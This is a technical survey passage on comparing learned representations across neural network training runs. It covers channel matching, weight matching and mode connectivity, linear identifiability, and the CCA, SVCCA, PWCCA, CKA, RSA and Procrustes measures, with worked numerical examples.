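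In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) describe it as well known that most of a representation's variance lies in relatively few directions, while many others hold little but noise. Two runs may therefore agree well on the high-variance directions and hardly at all on the noisy ones.

### Differences in architecture and training data

When two networks have different architectures, it is harder to say which features should correspond. The channels of a 256-channel layer cannot all be paired one to one with those of a 512-channel layer. A deeper network may use four layers to do what a shallower one does in two. Networks that downsample at different points have feature maps of different sizes, and a 26×26 map does not line up with a 52×52 one. In a network with shortcut connections, a late layer may still have features for simple edges as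 well as whole objects.

Training data matters because a feature is useful to a network only if it helps on the images the network is trained on. A tram feature doesn't help a detector trained on streets without trams. If the training images show stop signs on walls as well as on poles, relying on the pole helps less in detecting the signs. A later section reports how much each of these factors changes measured similarity.

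### Looking for each channel's counterpart

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues tried to find out how much of the difference between runs is only a difference in the order of the channels. They trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starts, reaching nearly equal accuracies of 58.65% to 58.84%. For every pair of channels from two networks, they computed the correlation of the channels' values over all validation images and positions. Correlation ignores scale, so a rescaled channel still counts as a perfect match.

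Li and colleagues first matched each channel to its most correlated counterpart in the other network, allowing several channels to share the same one. They then repeated the matching with each counterpart used only once. Both methods gave the same match for most of the well-matched channels. Where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six channels for human faces and another five, which would leave the sixth without a counterpart.

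| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share with no counterpart above 0.5 correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

The threshold is modest, since a correlation of 0.5 means that one channel accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance, but most channels in the later layers don't reach it. This makes channel labels less useful. Zhou and colleagues' raters confirmed a description for 194 of the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. If the networks in the two studies are comparable, about 192 of those 256 channels have no close counterpart in another training run, and they must include at least 130 of the 194 with confirmed descriptions.

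A channel that matches no single channel in the other network might still be a mixture of several. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each channel of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The predictions used an average of 4.7 channels in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In both layers, they were nearly as accurate as predictions made without the penalty. Small groups of channels in the two networks therefore seem to represent the same information, but along different axes within each group.

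The method did poorly from the third layer on. The lowest prediction error was 0.16 in the first layer but 0.42 in the fourth, on a roughly comparable scale. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the deeper features were unique to each network or the fitting had failed.

### Matching groups of channels

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, developed a more systematic test for groups of channels. The next layer uses only weighted sums of the channels, so if weighted sums of one group can reproduce every channel of another, and vice versa, the two groups supply the same information.

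The algorithm lists each channel's values over many images and positions. Starting with all the channels of a layer in both networks, it drops any channel whose list can't be reproduced, within a set tolerance, from the other network's remaining channels. It repeats this until it has no more channels to drop. The similarity score is the share of channels that remain.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each setting, using ResNet and VGG, a plain stack of 3×3 convolutions, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the deep networks, the score was almost zero for most convolutional layers, even though the two ResNets on CIFAR-10 reached 94% and 95% accuracy. Layers near the input scored higher, which they attributed to the shared pixels and the small filters. Layers near the output sometimes scored higher too, since accurate networks must end with similar class scores. Even there, very few small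 groups matched.

The test is strict, which may explain much of the result. If the other network can reproduce 90% of a channel's squared length, the remainder has √0.1, or about 32%, of the channel's length, so a tolerance of 30% excludes the channel. That leaves fewer channels for reproducing those of the other network, so more of those may be excluded in turn. A little noise in every channel could therefore exclude a whole layer, even if the two networks agreed on everything important.

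Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks really differ or the measure is a poor one. Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, replied with an example in which the score is 0 although the two representations are isomorphic as vector spaces. Isomorphism is weak evidence of agreement, because any two vector spaces of the same finite dimension are isomorphic, whatever their features respond to. The strictness of the tolerance is a better reason to doubt the score.

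### Matching the weights

Ainsworth and colleagues compare weights instead of activations, reasoning that two channels with similar incoming and outgoing weights probably do the same job. They look for the order of B's channels that minimizes the total squared difference between B's weights and A's. An exact search over all layers at once is not feasible, so they fix the order in every layer but one, find the best order for that layer, and repeat with other layers until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes and needs no images.

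They then tested the match by averaging the two networks' weights. Networks A and B from the start of this section show why channel order matters. Assume that each inactive channel has an input of exactly 0 before ReLU. Averaging the incoming weights gives the features (1.5, 3), and averaging the outgoing weights gives (3.5, 3). The sum is 1.5 × 3.5 + 3 × 3 = 14.25 instead of 6. If B's channels are swapped first, the averages are (4.5, 0) and (1.5, 5), and the sum is 6.75. The remaining error comes from the difference in scale, which reordering can't correct.

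Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most trained solutions are the same up to the order of their channels, so that no loss barrier remains between them once the channels are reordered to match. Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to remove the barrier between two separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, which seemed to support the conjecture. But this worked only in networks much wider than usual, with 32 times the normal number of channels for ResNet-20, and at normal width a barrier remained. For two ImageNet classifiers, matching the channels lowered the barrier by 67% but did not remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions by hand for which no reordering works, so any agreement must come from how training behaves and not from the architecture alone.

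Later work weakened the case for a one-to-one match. *REPAIR* (2022) lowered the barrier for a standard-width ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 16% to 1.5%, but only by rescaling the channels of the merged network. Perfectly matched channels would not need this correction. If two channels have the same variance but a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 75% of that variance, and the loss of signal can build up over many layers.

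*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) found that matching mainly aligns the directions in which each layer's weights have the largest effect, and brings the weights of two networks less close together than people had thought. This is consistent with separate training runs agreeing on a few strong directions and differing on many weak ones. Networks trained on many classes also remain hard to match. In *Model Merging* (2026), weight matching left a loss barrier of more than 1 between ResNets of eight times the usual width on CIFAR-100, where random guessing among the 100 classes gives a loss of about 4.6.

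The most damaging result came from Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), who averaged very wide networks without matching them first and still got accurate ones (*Do We Really Need Permutations?*). With ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, averaging lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points without matching and 5.1 with it. For VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, the drops were 1.3 and 7.0 points. These are averages over three merges and vary a lot, so matching may not do harm, but it clearly didn't help. Randomly shuffling the channels before averaging also did little damage.

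Their explanation is that each network uses only a small part of a very wide layer, and the two parts hardly overlap. After averaging, the merged network runs both computations side by side, and its output is close to an average of the two original outputs. This fails when the training settings make the networks use more of each layer. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) and *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describe the merged networks the same way. A low barrier between two wide networks is therefore not good evidence that their channels respond to the same things.

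Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use rotations and general invertible maps in addition to reordering, where the architecture permits them. With these transformations, they found low or zero barriers between separately trained vision transformers, and between separately trained GPT-2-type language models.

### Agreement that the output forces

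There are also theoretical reasons to expect some agreement. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, two classifiers with identical outputs have last-layer features that differ only by an invertible linear map. This property is called linear identifiability.

The proof applies to networks that score each class by taking the dot product of the feature vector and that class's weights, then turn the scores into probabilities with softmax. Softmax makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score, so the logarithm of the ratio of two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their scores. That difference is the dot product of the feature vector and the difference between the two classes' weights.

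Networks A and B each use two features to classify images as car, person or sign. In A, the weights for "car" minus those for "person" are (1, 0), and the weights for "car" minus those for "sign" are (0, 1). An image with features (2, 1) in A therefore has log probability ratios of 2 for car to person and 1 for car to sign. In B, the same weight differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1). If B gives the same probabilities, its features u and v must satisfy u + v = 2 and u − v = 1, so they are 1.5 and 0.5. For every image where the two networks give the same probabilities, B's first feature is half the sum of A's two features, and its second is half their difference. Anyone who knows both sets of class weights can convert one network's features into the other's.

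With M features, the proof needs M independent equations like these, and so at least M + 1 classes. AlexNet has 4,096 features before its 1,000 class scores, so it has far too few classes. The detector YOLOv3 has the same problem. It gives each class its own yes-or-no score instead of using softmax, so the theorem does not apply directly, but we can still count the equations. On the 13×13 grid, the head computes 255 numbers per cell from 1,024 channels. Two such detectors with identical raw outputs would have to agree on at most 255 directions, and at least 769 could differ freely.

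The theorem also assumes that the outputs are exactly equal for every input, which doesn't happen in separate training runs. It covers only the layer just before the output. Roeder and colleagues therefore used canonical correlation analysis, which the next section explains, to test how closely real networks approach the ideal.

The first experiment was a simulation that met all the conditions, with two features and 18 classes. After about 4,000 training steps, the features of two networks were almost exactly linear maps of each other. In the second experiment, networks learned from CIFAR-10, without class labels, to pick the bottom part of an image that belongs with a given top part. Their features became more similar with longer training, more data and larger networks. In four GPT-2 models of different sizes, the last layer agreed more closely than three earlier ones. None of the experiments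 tested classifiers trained on labelled photographs, the closest case to a detector.

Even perfect linear agreement between two detectors would not show that their features correspond to real things such as wheels and poles, and both detectors could still rely on the pole. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that Roeder and colleagues relate two learned representations to each other, not to the true factors behind the data.

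### Contravariance theory

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) extends the argument to earlier layers and single channels. It starts from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve a hard task should resemble one another.

According to the first theorem, if a linear map plus a constant turns A's values before ReLU into B's in each of two neighbouring layers, then every channel of A that the task uses must match a single channel of B, up to scale. This is because ReLU treats the channel axes differently from other directions.

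Suppose B's values before ReLU were A's, rotated clockwise by 45 degrees. Two images with values (3, −1) and (3, −2) in A would have values (1.41, −2.83) and (0.71, −3.54) in B. After ReLU, A gives (3, 0) for both images, while B gives (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0). No linear map can turn A's single result into B's two. If the networks still agree at the next layer, and that layer uses these channels, the axes can't have been rotated this way.

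The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of matched channels, m/d, where d is the number of channels in the layer and m is the fewest channels a network of that design can use and still solve the task equally well. If a layer has 512 channels and the task needs 128, the theorem guarantees a match for only 25% of them.

A second theorem works backwards from the output. If two networks agree up to a linear map at a late layer, and every layer in between is minimal, meaning it has no redundant channels, then the agreement extends to the earlier layers one by one. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi call this effect zippering.

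Yamins and Nayebi also derive a version of the theorem that allows for errors, because real networks never agree perfectly. In this version, an error at the late layer can grow by some factor with each layer back, so the theorem guarantees less. If the factor were 2, the error could be about 1,000 times as large after ten layers, and the theorem could easily guarantee nothing. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate these factors for any real network.

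Thobani and colleagues compared AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds. In each layer, the networks were close to a linear match before the nonlinear step, much further apart after it, and closer again in the next layer. This suggests that each layer removes some of the differences specific to a seed. It may also partly explain the low scores in the earlier studies by Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues, which both measured channels after ReLU.

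It doesn't explain all of them. A channel that matches another up to a positive factor before ReLU also matches it afterwards, so the 92% of channels in AlexNet's fourth layer that have no close counterpart are evidence against a full match there. Either that layer is far from minimal, or the networks' outputs do not agree closely enough for the theorem to imply much. Yamins and Nayebi cite more recent comparisons in which one-to-one matching scores are clearly above chance, but this is a much weaker result than a match for every used channel.

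The main open question is what share of each layer a task requires. Yamins and Nayebi expect the share to be moderate or high in practice, because the layers of image classifiers are narrow compared with the variety of ImageNet and because larger language models keep improving. They leave open whether training tends to lead networks towards the exceptional weight settings. To estimate the share, they propose removing channels or retraining with narrower layers until performance drops.

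## Measuring similarity with canonical correlation: CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

A search for matching channels misses agreement along other directions, for example when one network's features are a rotated copy of another's. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can find this agreement by looking for weighted sums of each network's features that rise and fall together across images. Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936, and *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to use it to compare the layers of deep networks.

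### The CCA algorithm

CCA takes two representation matrices computed on the same n images, with one row per image. In this example, four networks (X, Y, Z and V) each give two features for four images.

| Image | X | Y | Z | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 7) |
| 2 | (3, −1) | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (1, −7) |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (1, −3) | (−1, −1) |
| 4 | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−1, −3) | (−1, 1) |

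To compare X with Y, the steps are:

1. Centre every column. The columns here already have a mean of 0.
2. Find an orthonormal basis for the columns of each matrix, meaning columns of length 1, at right angles to one another, whose weighted sums can reproduce all the original columns. Call these bases Q_X and Q_Y. The columns of X, (3, 3, −3, −3) and (1, −1, 1, −1), are already at right angles, so it is enough to divide them by their lengths, 6 and 2. This gives (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½).
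3. Compute the matrix Q_XᵀQ_Y. Each entry is the correlation between a column of Q_X and a column of Q_Y.
4. Find the singular values of this matrix. They are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, in descending order, one for each feature of the smaller layer.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, and the singular values are the stretch factors. In CCA, the two rotations give each network new axes, so that each axis in one network correlates with at most one axis in the other. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of X's features and any weighted sum of Y's. The second is the highest between sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on.

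Y has the same orthonormal basis as X, so Q_XᵀQ_Y has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and both canonical correlations are 1. Z has the same two basis columns in the opposite order, so the ones in Q_XᵀQ_Z are off the diagonal, but both singular values are still 1. CCA therefore scores both Y and Z as identical to X.

V only partly agrees with X. Their first basis columns are the same. V's second column, (0.7, −0.7, −0.1, 0.1), has a correlation of 0.6 with X's second column and 0 with X's first, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6.

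Researchers usually turn the correlations into one score by taking either their mean or the mean of their squares. For X and V, the mean, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p, is 0.8, and the mean of the squares, (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²)/p, is 0.68. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that the mean of the squares equals the share of the variance in Q_X that a linear regression on the other network's features explains.

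### SVCCA: dropping the weak directions

CCA gives every direction the same weight, however little the activations vary along it. Suppose two layers have 200 features each and share 50 directions, while their other 150 directions are unrelated noise. With enough images, CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 and 150 close to 0. The mean correlation is about 0.25, even if the noise is too weak to affect either network's output.

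SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first removes low-variance directions from each representation, keeping just enough of the largest principal components to account for 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on these components and takes the mean correlation. In the example, the score rises to about 1 if the noise accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

The cut-off makes the score depend on the scale of the features. X's first feature has variance 9 and its second has variance 1. With a 99% cut-off, SVCCA keeps both, and X scores 1 with Y and with Z. With a 90% cut-off, it keeps only the first feature of X and the second features of Y and Z. X still scores 1 with Z, but its score with Y falls to 0 because X's first feature separates images 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, while Y's second separates images 1 and 3 from 2 and 4.

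Raghu and colleagues also define the cut-off as 99% of the variance in their main text, but use the sum of the singular values in their appendix. Singular values are proportional to the square root of the variance, so the appendix rule keeps more directions. X's singular values are 6 and 2, so its first component accounts for 90% of the variance but only 75% of the sum. A 90% cut-off would keep only that component under the variance rule, but both components under the appendix rule.

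The effect of scale also appears in real networks. Raghu and colleagues found that batch normalization layers were almost perfectly similar to the layers before them, as expected when a layer only shifts and rescales each channel. The score fell slightly short of 1 because rescaling changed which directions accounted for 99% of the variance.

### What SVCCA found about training runs

When Raghu and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from two random starts, the layers near the input and output agreed well and the middle layers agreed less. A ResNet and a plain convolutional network were also most alike in their lower layers.

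They then tested whether the directions that two runs share matter for accuracy. In a fully connected layer, where every feature depends on the whole previous layer, they kept only the top 25 SVCCA directions out of 512 dimensions. The network was nearly as accurate as before, without retraining. They needed far more single features to do as well, whether they chose them at random or by highest activation. Even 100 well-chosen features preserved less accuracy than the top 20 directions, which suggests that each of those directions is spread over at least five features on average. An engineer who labels single channels could therefore miss much of what two runs have in common.

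Raghu and colleagues compared each layer at many points in training with its own final state. Layers near the input generally settled first. This led them to try "freeze training", which stops updating these layers one after another while the later ones continue to learn. It saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

### PWCCA: weighting the directions

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They compared the 100 directions that had settled best by an early point in training with the 100 that had settled worst. The settled directions stayed stable for the rest of training and the others did not, so they concluded that the unstable ones were probably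 noise.

Their method, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of the original features:

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

Here xⱼ is column j of X, and hᵢ is the weighted sum of X's features that gave the correlation ρᵢ, scaled to length 1. The angle brackets stand for the dot product. For X and V, the weights are 6 and 2, so the score is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.6)/8 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the plain mean.

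The score depends on which network's features are used to compute the weights. With V's features, the weights are 2 and 10, and the score is only (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.6)/12 = 0.67. PWCCA is also close to ordinary linear regression. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the dot products and the correlations makes the formula give exactly the share of X's variance that a regression on the other network's features explains.

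Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial data with 200 features and 2,000 data points, where some features carried a shared signal and the rest were noise. As the share of noise grew, the plain mean fell sharply but PWCCA hardly changed. SVCCA did better than the plain mean but worse than PWCCA. The noise in this test was weaker than the signal, and PWCCA relies on this because it gives weak directions little weight, even those that are useful.

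### What PWCCA found about labels, width and learning rate

Morcos and colleagues next trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. One group learned the true labels, and another learned labels shuffled once at random. Networks can learn shuffled labels only by memorizing the images. The researchers averaged each channel over its positions and measured PWCCA distance, which is 1 minus the PWCCA score.

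In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more alike than the memorizing ones, although the distances between them were still well above zero. The memorizing networks were no closer to one another than to the networks trained on true labels, even though they had all learned the same shuffled labels.

Wider networks also agreed more. When Morcos and colleagues increased the number of channels from a quarter to seven times the standard width, the distance between trained networks fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. The distance between untrained networks fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect came from training. The researchers compared 128 randomly chosen channels of the final layer at every width so that layer size would not distort the result.

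Across these networks, distance had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues suggest that distance might predict accuracy without any test images. But width could explain much of this correlation, since the wider networks were both more accurate and more alike. Their suggestion would be more convincing if similarity also predicted accuracy among networks of the same width.

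In a larger experiment, they trained 200 networks with the same architecture but different random starts and learning rates (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights). The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, although many had similar test accuracy. Two detectors could therefore differ more if they were trained with different settings as well as different random starts.

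### How much the averaging matters

A tutorial for the SVCCA code, notebook.community's *001 Introduction*, compares a 500-feature layer across two training runs of a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The comparison uses 10,000 images. The tutorial also gives a null baseline, the score for two unrelated representations, which here are tables of random numbers.

| Score | Two training runs | Random numbers |
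|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 canonical correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 highest | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 components | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The same two networks score anywhere from 0.41 to 0.96, so a canonical correlation score means little unless the averaging method and baseline are reported with it. The baseline is above zero because CCA searches all possible weighted sums and some of them agree by chance, an effect that grows with fewer images. The tutorial recommends five to ten times as many data points as features, but random numbers still score 0.19 here with twenty times as many.

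### The case for ignoring every invertible linear change

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear change to either representation, including stretches. The argument for ignoring stretches is that the next layer can undo them just as it can undo rotations. For example, if Y is X with the first feature divided by 3 and the second multiplied by 3, the next layer can cancel the difference by multiplying its first weight by 3 and dividing its second by 3. In general, if the features change from X to XA, replacing the next layer's weights W with A⁻¹W gives the same result, because XAA⁻¹W = XW.

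Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, tested similarity measures on this kind of harmless change by rescaling the channels of trained image classifiers and compensating in the next layer, so that each copy computed the same function as the original. None of the eight measures that returned a value scored the copies as identical. Plain CCA and PWCCA would, but SVCCA does not because it applies a variance cut-off before CCA.

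PWCCA passes this test only because every correlation between a network and its rescaled copy is 1, which makes any weighted average of them 1 as well. When the correlations differ, the PWCCA score depends on scale. For example, tripling X's second feature raises that feature's weight from 2 to 6 and lowers the PWCCA score with V from 0.9 to 0.8.

### Too many features for the images

Kornblith and colleagues proved that an index with this invariance cannot distinguish between representations when a layer has at least as many features as there are images. Their Theorem 1 covers two representations X and Y of n images, both of rank n, meaning that no image's row is a weighted sum of the others. Any index that is unaffected by invertible linear changes gives X and Y the same score when each is compared with any third representation.

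The proof starts with the case of exactly as many features as images, where X and Y are square matrices with inverses. The matrix A = X⁻¹Y then turns X into Y, since XX⁻¹Y = Y. The index doesn't change under this transformation, so its value is the same for X and Y. If there are more features than images, adding suitable rows makes both matrices square and invertible, and the same argument applies. The theorem holds for every index with this invariance.

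CCA starts to fail even before this limit. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) points out that if one layer has p₁ features, the other has p₂, and p₁ + p₂ > n, then at least p₁ + p₂ − n canonical correlations are exactly 1, whatever the features respond to. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) explains that this happens because two subspaces must share at least one direction if their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space containing them.

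Centring removes one more dimension, so in the example with four images, each network's two features span a plane in a three-dimensional space. Any two planes through the origin of that space share a line. The first correlation between X and V therefore had to be 1, and only the second, 0.6, shows how well they agree.

Convolutional layers easily reach the limit because flattening gives them so many features. YOLOv3's 512-channel layer, for example, has 346,112. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional layers have more features than their training set has images, and they find it unnatural to need more images for a comparison than for training.

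Pooling leaves that layer with 512 features, still too many for the 200 images that Ljungqvist and colleagues used. If the features of both detectors span all 199 directions in which 200 centred images can vary, every canonical correlation is 1, even if the detectors have nothing in common. By the tutorial's rule, 512 features require about 2,560 to 5,120 images.

Another option is to treat every position as a separate data point. The 200 images then give 200 × 676 = 135,200 rows for 512 channels. Raghu and colleagues recommend this for comparing the same layer in two runs. In notebook.community's *002 CCA for Convolutional Layers*, 1,000 images with 16×16 positions give 256,000 rows for 64 channels, and using only some of these rows hardly changes the result. But neighbouring positions respond to overlapping parts of the image, so 135,200 rows contain much less independent evidence than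 135,200 images would. The maps must also be the same size, which may require pooling both or enlarging the smaller one by interpolation.

The first step of SVCCA also helps, because it leaves fewer directions to compare. However, its 99% cut-off does not depend on the number of images, so it may still keep too many directions.

### Scale matters during training

More images would solve the problem in Theorem 1, but Kornblith and colleagues also have a deeper objection, which is that stretching the features affects training even though the next layer could undo the stretch. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions with the most variance.

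Suppose a linear layer learns from X with mean squared error loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies the remaining error in a weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the feature's variance. For X's first feature, this factor is 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.1, so almost no error is left after ten steps. For the second feature, the factor is 0.9, so 35% of the error is left. The pattern is reversed for a layer that learns from Y. If training stops after ten steps, the two layers will have learned different things, even though both could eventually reach the same solution.

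Scale also tends to be consistent between training runs. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks from different random starts had similar large principal components, so the distances between their representations of images were similar too. CCA discards this information, so two networks that agree only on their strongest directions can get the same score as two that agree only on their weakest. CCA also did badly when Kornblith and colleagues used it to match the layers of separately trained networks. According to *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), centered kernel alignment (CKA) has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing networks from different random starts, though *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) still applies a variant of SVCCA to language models.

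Y and Z differ in the distances between images. In X, image 1 is 2 away from image 2 and 6 away from image 3. Z only swaps the two features, so these distances stay the same. Y reverses them, so image 1's nearest neighbour is image 3. CCA gives Y and Z each a perfect score when compared with X, so telling them apart requires an index that depends on the distances between images.

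## Measuring similarity by how images are arranged: CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance

To tell Y from Z, a researcher can measure how similar every pair of images is in each network, then compare the lists of similarities for Y and Z with the list for X. This avoids having to work out which channels correspond. The layers can have different numbers of channels, because all the lists cover the same pairs of images.

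### Linear CKA

A simple measure of the similarity between two images is the dot product of their centred feature vectors. In X, image 1 is (3, 1) and image 2 is (3, −1), so their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8. For images 1 and 3 it is −9 + 1 = −8. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot products for all pairs. Its first row, for image 1 paired with images 1 to 4, is 10, 8, −8, −10. ZZᵀ has the same first row, but the first row of YYᵀ is 10, −8, 8, −10.

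To compare two of these tables, multiply the matching entries and add up the products. For X and Y, the first row gives 100 − 64 − 64 + 100 = 72. The other three rows give the same, so the total is 288. Kornblith and colleagues use an identity that gets this number from the features instead:

Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The second step works because moving the first X to the end of the product doesn't change the trace. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of one feature of Y with one feature of X, taken over all images. The first features, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (3, 3, −3, −3), give 12. The second features also give 12, and the mixed pairs give 0, so the squared entries again sum to 144 + 144 = 288.

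The identity also saves work. For 200 images and 346,112 flattened features, XXᵀ has 40,000 entries, while YᵀX would have about 120 billion.

The total grows with the size of the features, so linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) divides it by the size of each table:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

For centred features, the result lies between 0 and 1. For X and Y it is 288/1312, or about 0.22, and for X and Z it is 1312/1312 = 1. CCA gave a score of 1 in both cases.

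### CKA as a weighted form of CCA

The difference comes from how the two methods weight directions. Let uᵢ be the values of the images along principal component i of X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the variance along that component. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared canonical correlation is

Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p

and that linear CKA is

Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²)

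Both formulas add up the squared overlaps between the two networks' components, but CKA first multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of the two components. X and Y share both directions, but the variances are 9 and 1 in X and 1 and 9 in Y, so their CKA is (9 × 1 + 1 × 9)/(81 + 1) = 18/82, or 0.22 again. X and V had a mean canonical correlation of 0.8, but their CKA is only 0.08 because V's strong direction, with variance 25, has a correlation of 0.6 with X's weak one, and V's weak direction matches X's strong one.

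The weighting can also produce a high score from little agreement. Suppose two layers share one direction with variance 100, and each layer has nine other directions with variance 10 that are unrelated to the other layer. The shared direction contributes 100² = 10,000 to the numerator, and the denominator is 10,000 + 9 × 100 = 10,900. CKA is 0.92, even though 90 of the 190 units of variance in each layer have no counterpart in the other and the mean canonical correlation is 0.1.

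Which of these two scores is more accurate depends on whether the weak directions matter to the network. Kornblith and colleagues favour the weighting because scale affects training. But Yamins and Nayebi prove that linear CKA can fall below 1 even when a linear map turns one network's features exactly into the other's. A network's channels can be rescaled or duplicated without changing its output, but this changes how much weight CKA gives each direction. Yamins and Nayebi propose a version of CKA that first removes the effects of this rescaling and duplication.

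### Other kernels

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two images from their feature vectors, and the dot product is only one choice. The general form of CKA uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With K and L as the tables of kernel values for the two networks,

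HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L)/√(HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L))

The matrix H centres the tables, so each row and column sums to 0. When the kernel is the dot product, HSIC equals the sum of the squared covariances between the two networks' features, and the second formula becomes linear CKA.

The usual alternative to the linear kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two images. Its value falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows, and a smaller σ makes it fall faster. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between images. In X the median distance is 6, so a fraction of 0.4 gives σ = 2.4. Images 1 and 2 then have a similarity of 0.71, and images 1 and 3 only 0.04. The CKA between X and Y is 0.38, compared with 0.22 for the linear kernel. Kornblith and colleagues mainly used the linear kernel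 because the two gave similar results in most of their experiments.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists were comparing tables of image pairs long before CKA became popular. In 2008, Kriegeskorte and colleagues named the approach representational similarity analysis (RSA). According to the review *Representational geometry*, its main attraction is that it avoids matching the neurons of one brain with those of another, or with the units of a model, which generally requires a separate experiment. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the table of distances as a record of which distinctions a brain region or model emphasizes. The steps are:

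1. Compute a distance between every pair of images in each network.
2. Write the distances for each network as one list. For n images it has n(n − 1)/2 entries, or 19,900 for 200 images.
3. Compare the two lists, traditionally with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances.

For the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4, the squared distances are 4, 36, 40, 40, 36, 4 in X and 36, 4, 40, 40, 4, 36 in Y. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.5. Their cosine similarity is 0.65, well above the 0.22 from CKA.

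Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, explains the gap. If the tables of squared distances are centred as in CKA, their cosine similarity equals linear CKA, so the 0.65 becomes 0.22. Without centring, the RSA score can be positive even when the features are unrelated. Suppose three images have the values 1, −1 and 0 on the only feature of one network and 1, 1 and −2 on the only feature of another. The features are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0, but the squared distances are 4, 1, 1 and 0, 9, 9, which have a cosine similarity of 1/3. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane scores lower than this. He leaves open whether centring is always desirable. His result doesn't cover the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances.

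### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

Another approach is to lay one cloud of images over the other. After centring both representations and scaling each so that its squared entries sum to 1, find the rotation of Y that brings every image as close as possible to its position in X. The Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared gaps that remain:

d = min_Q ‖X − YQ‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

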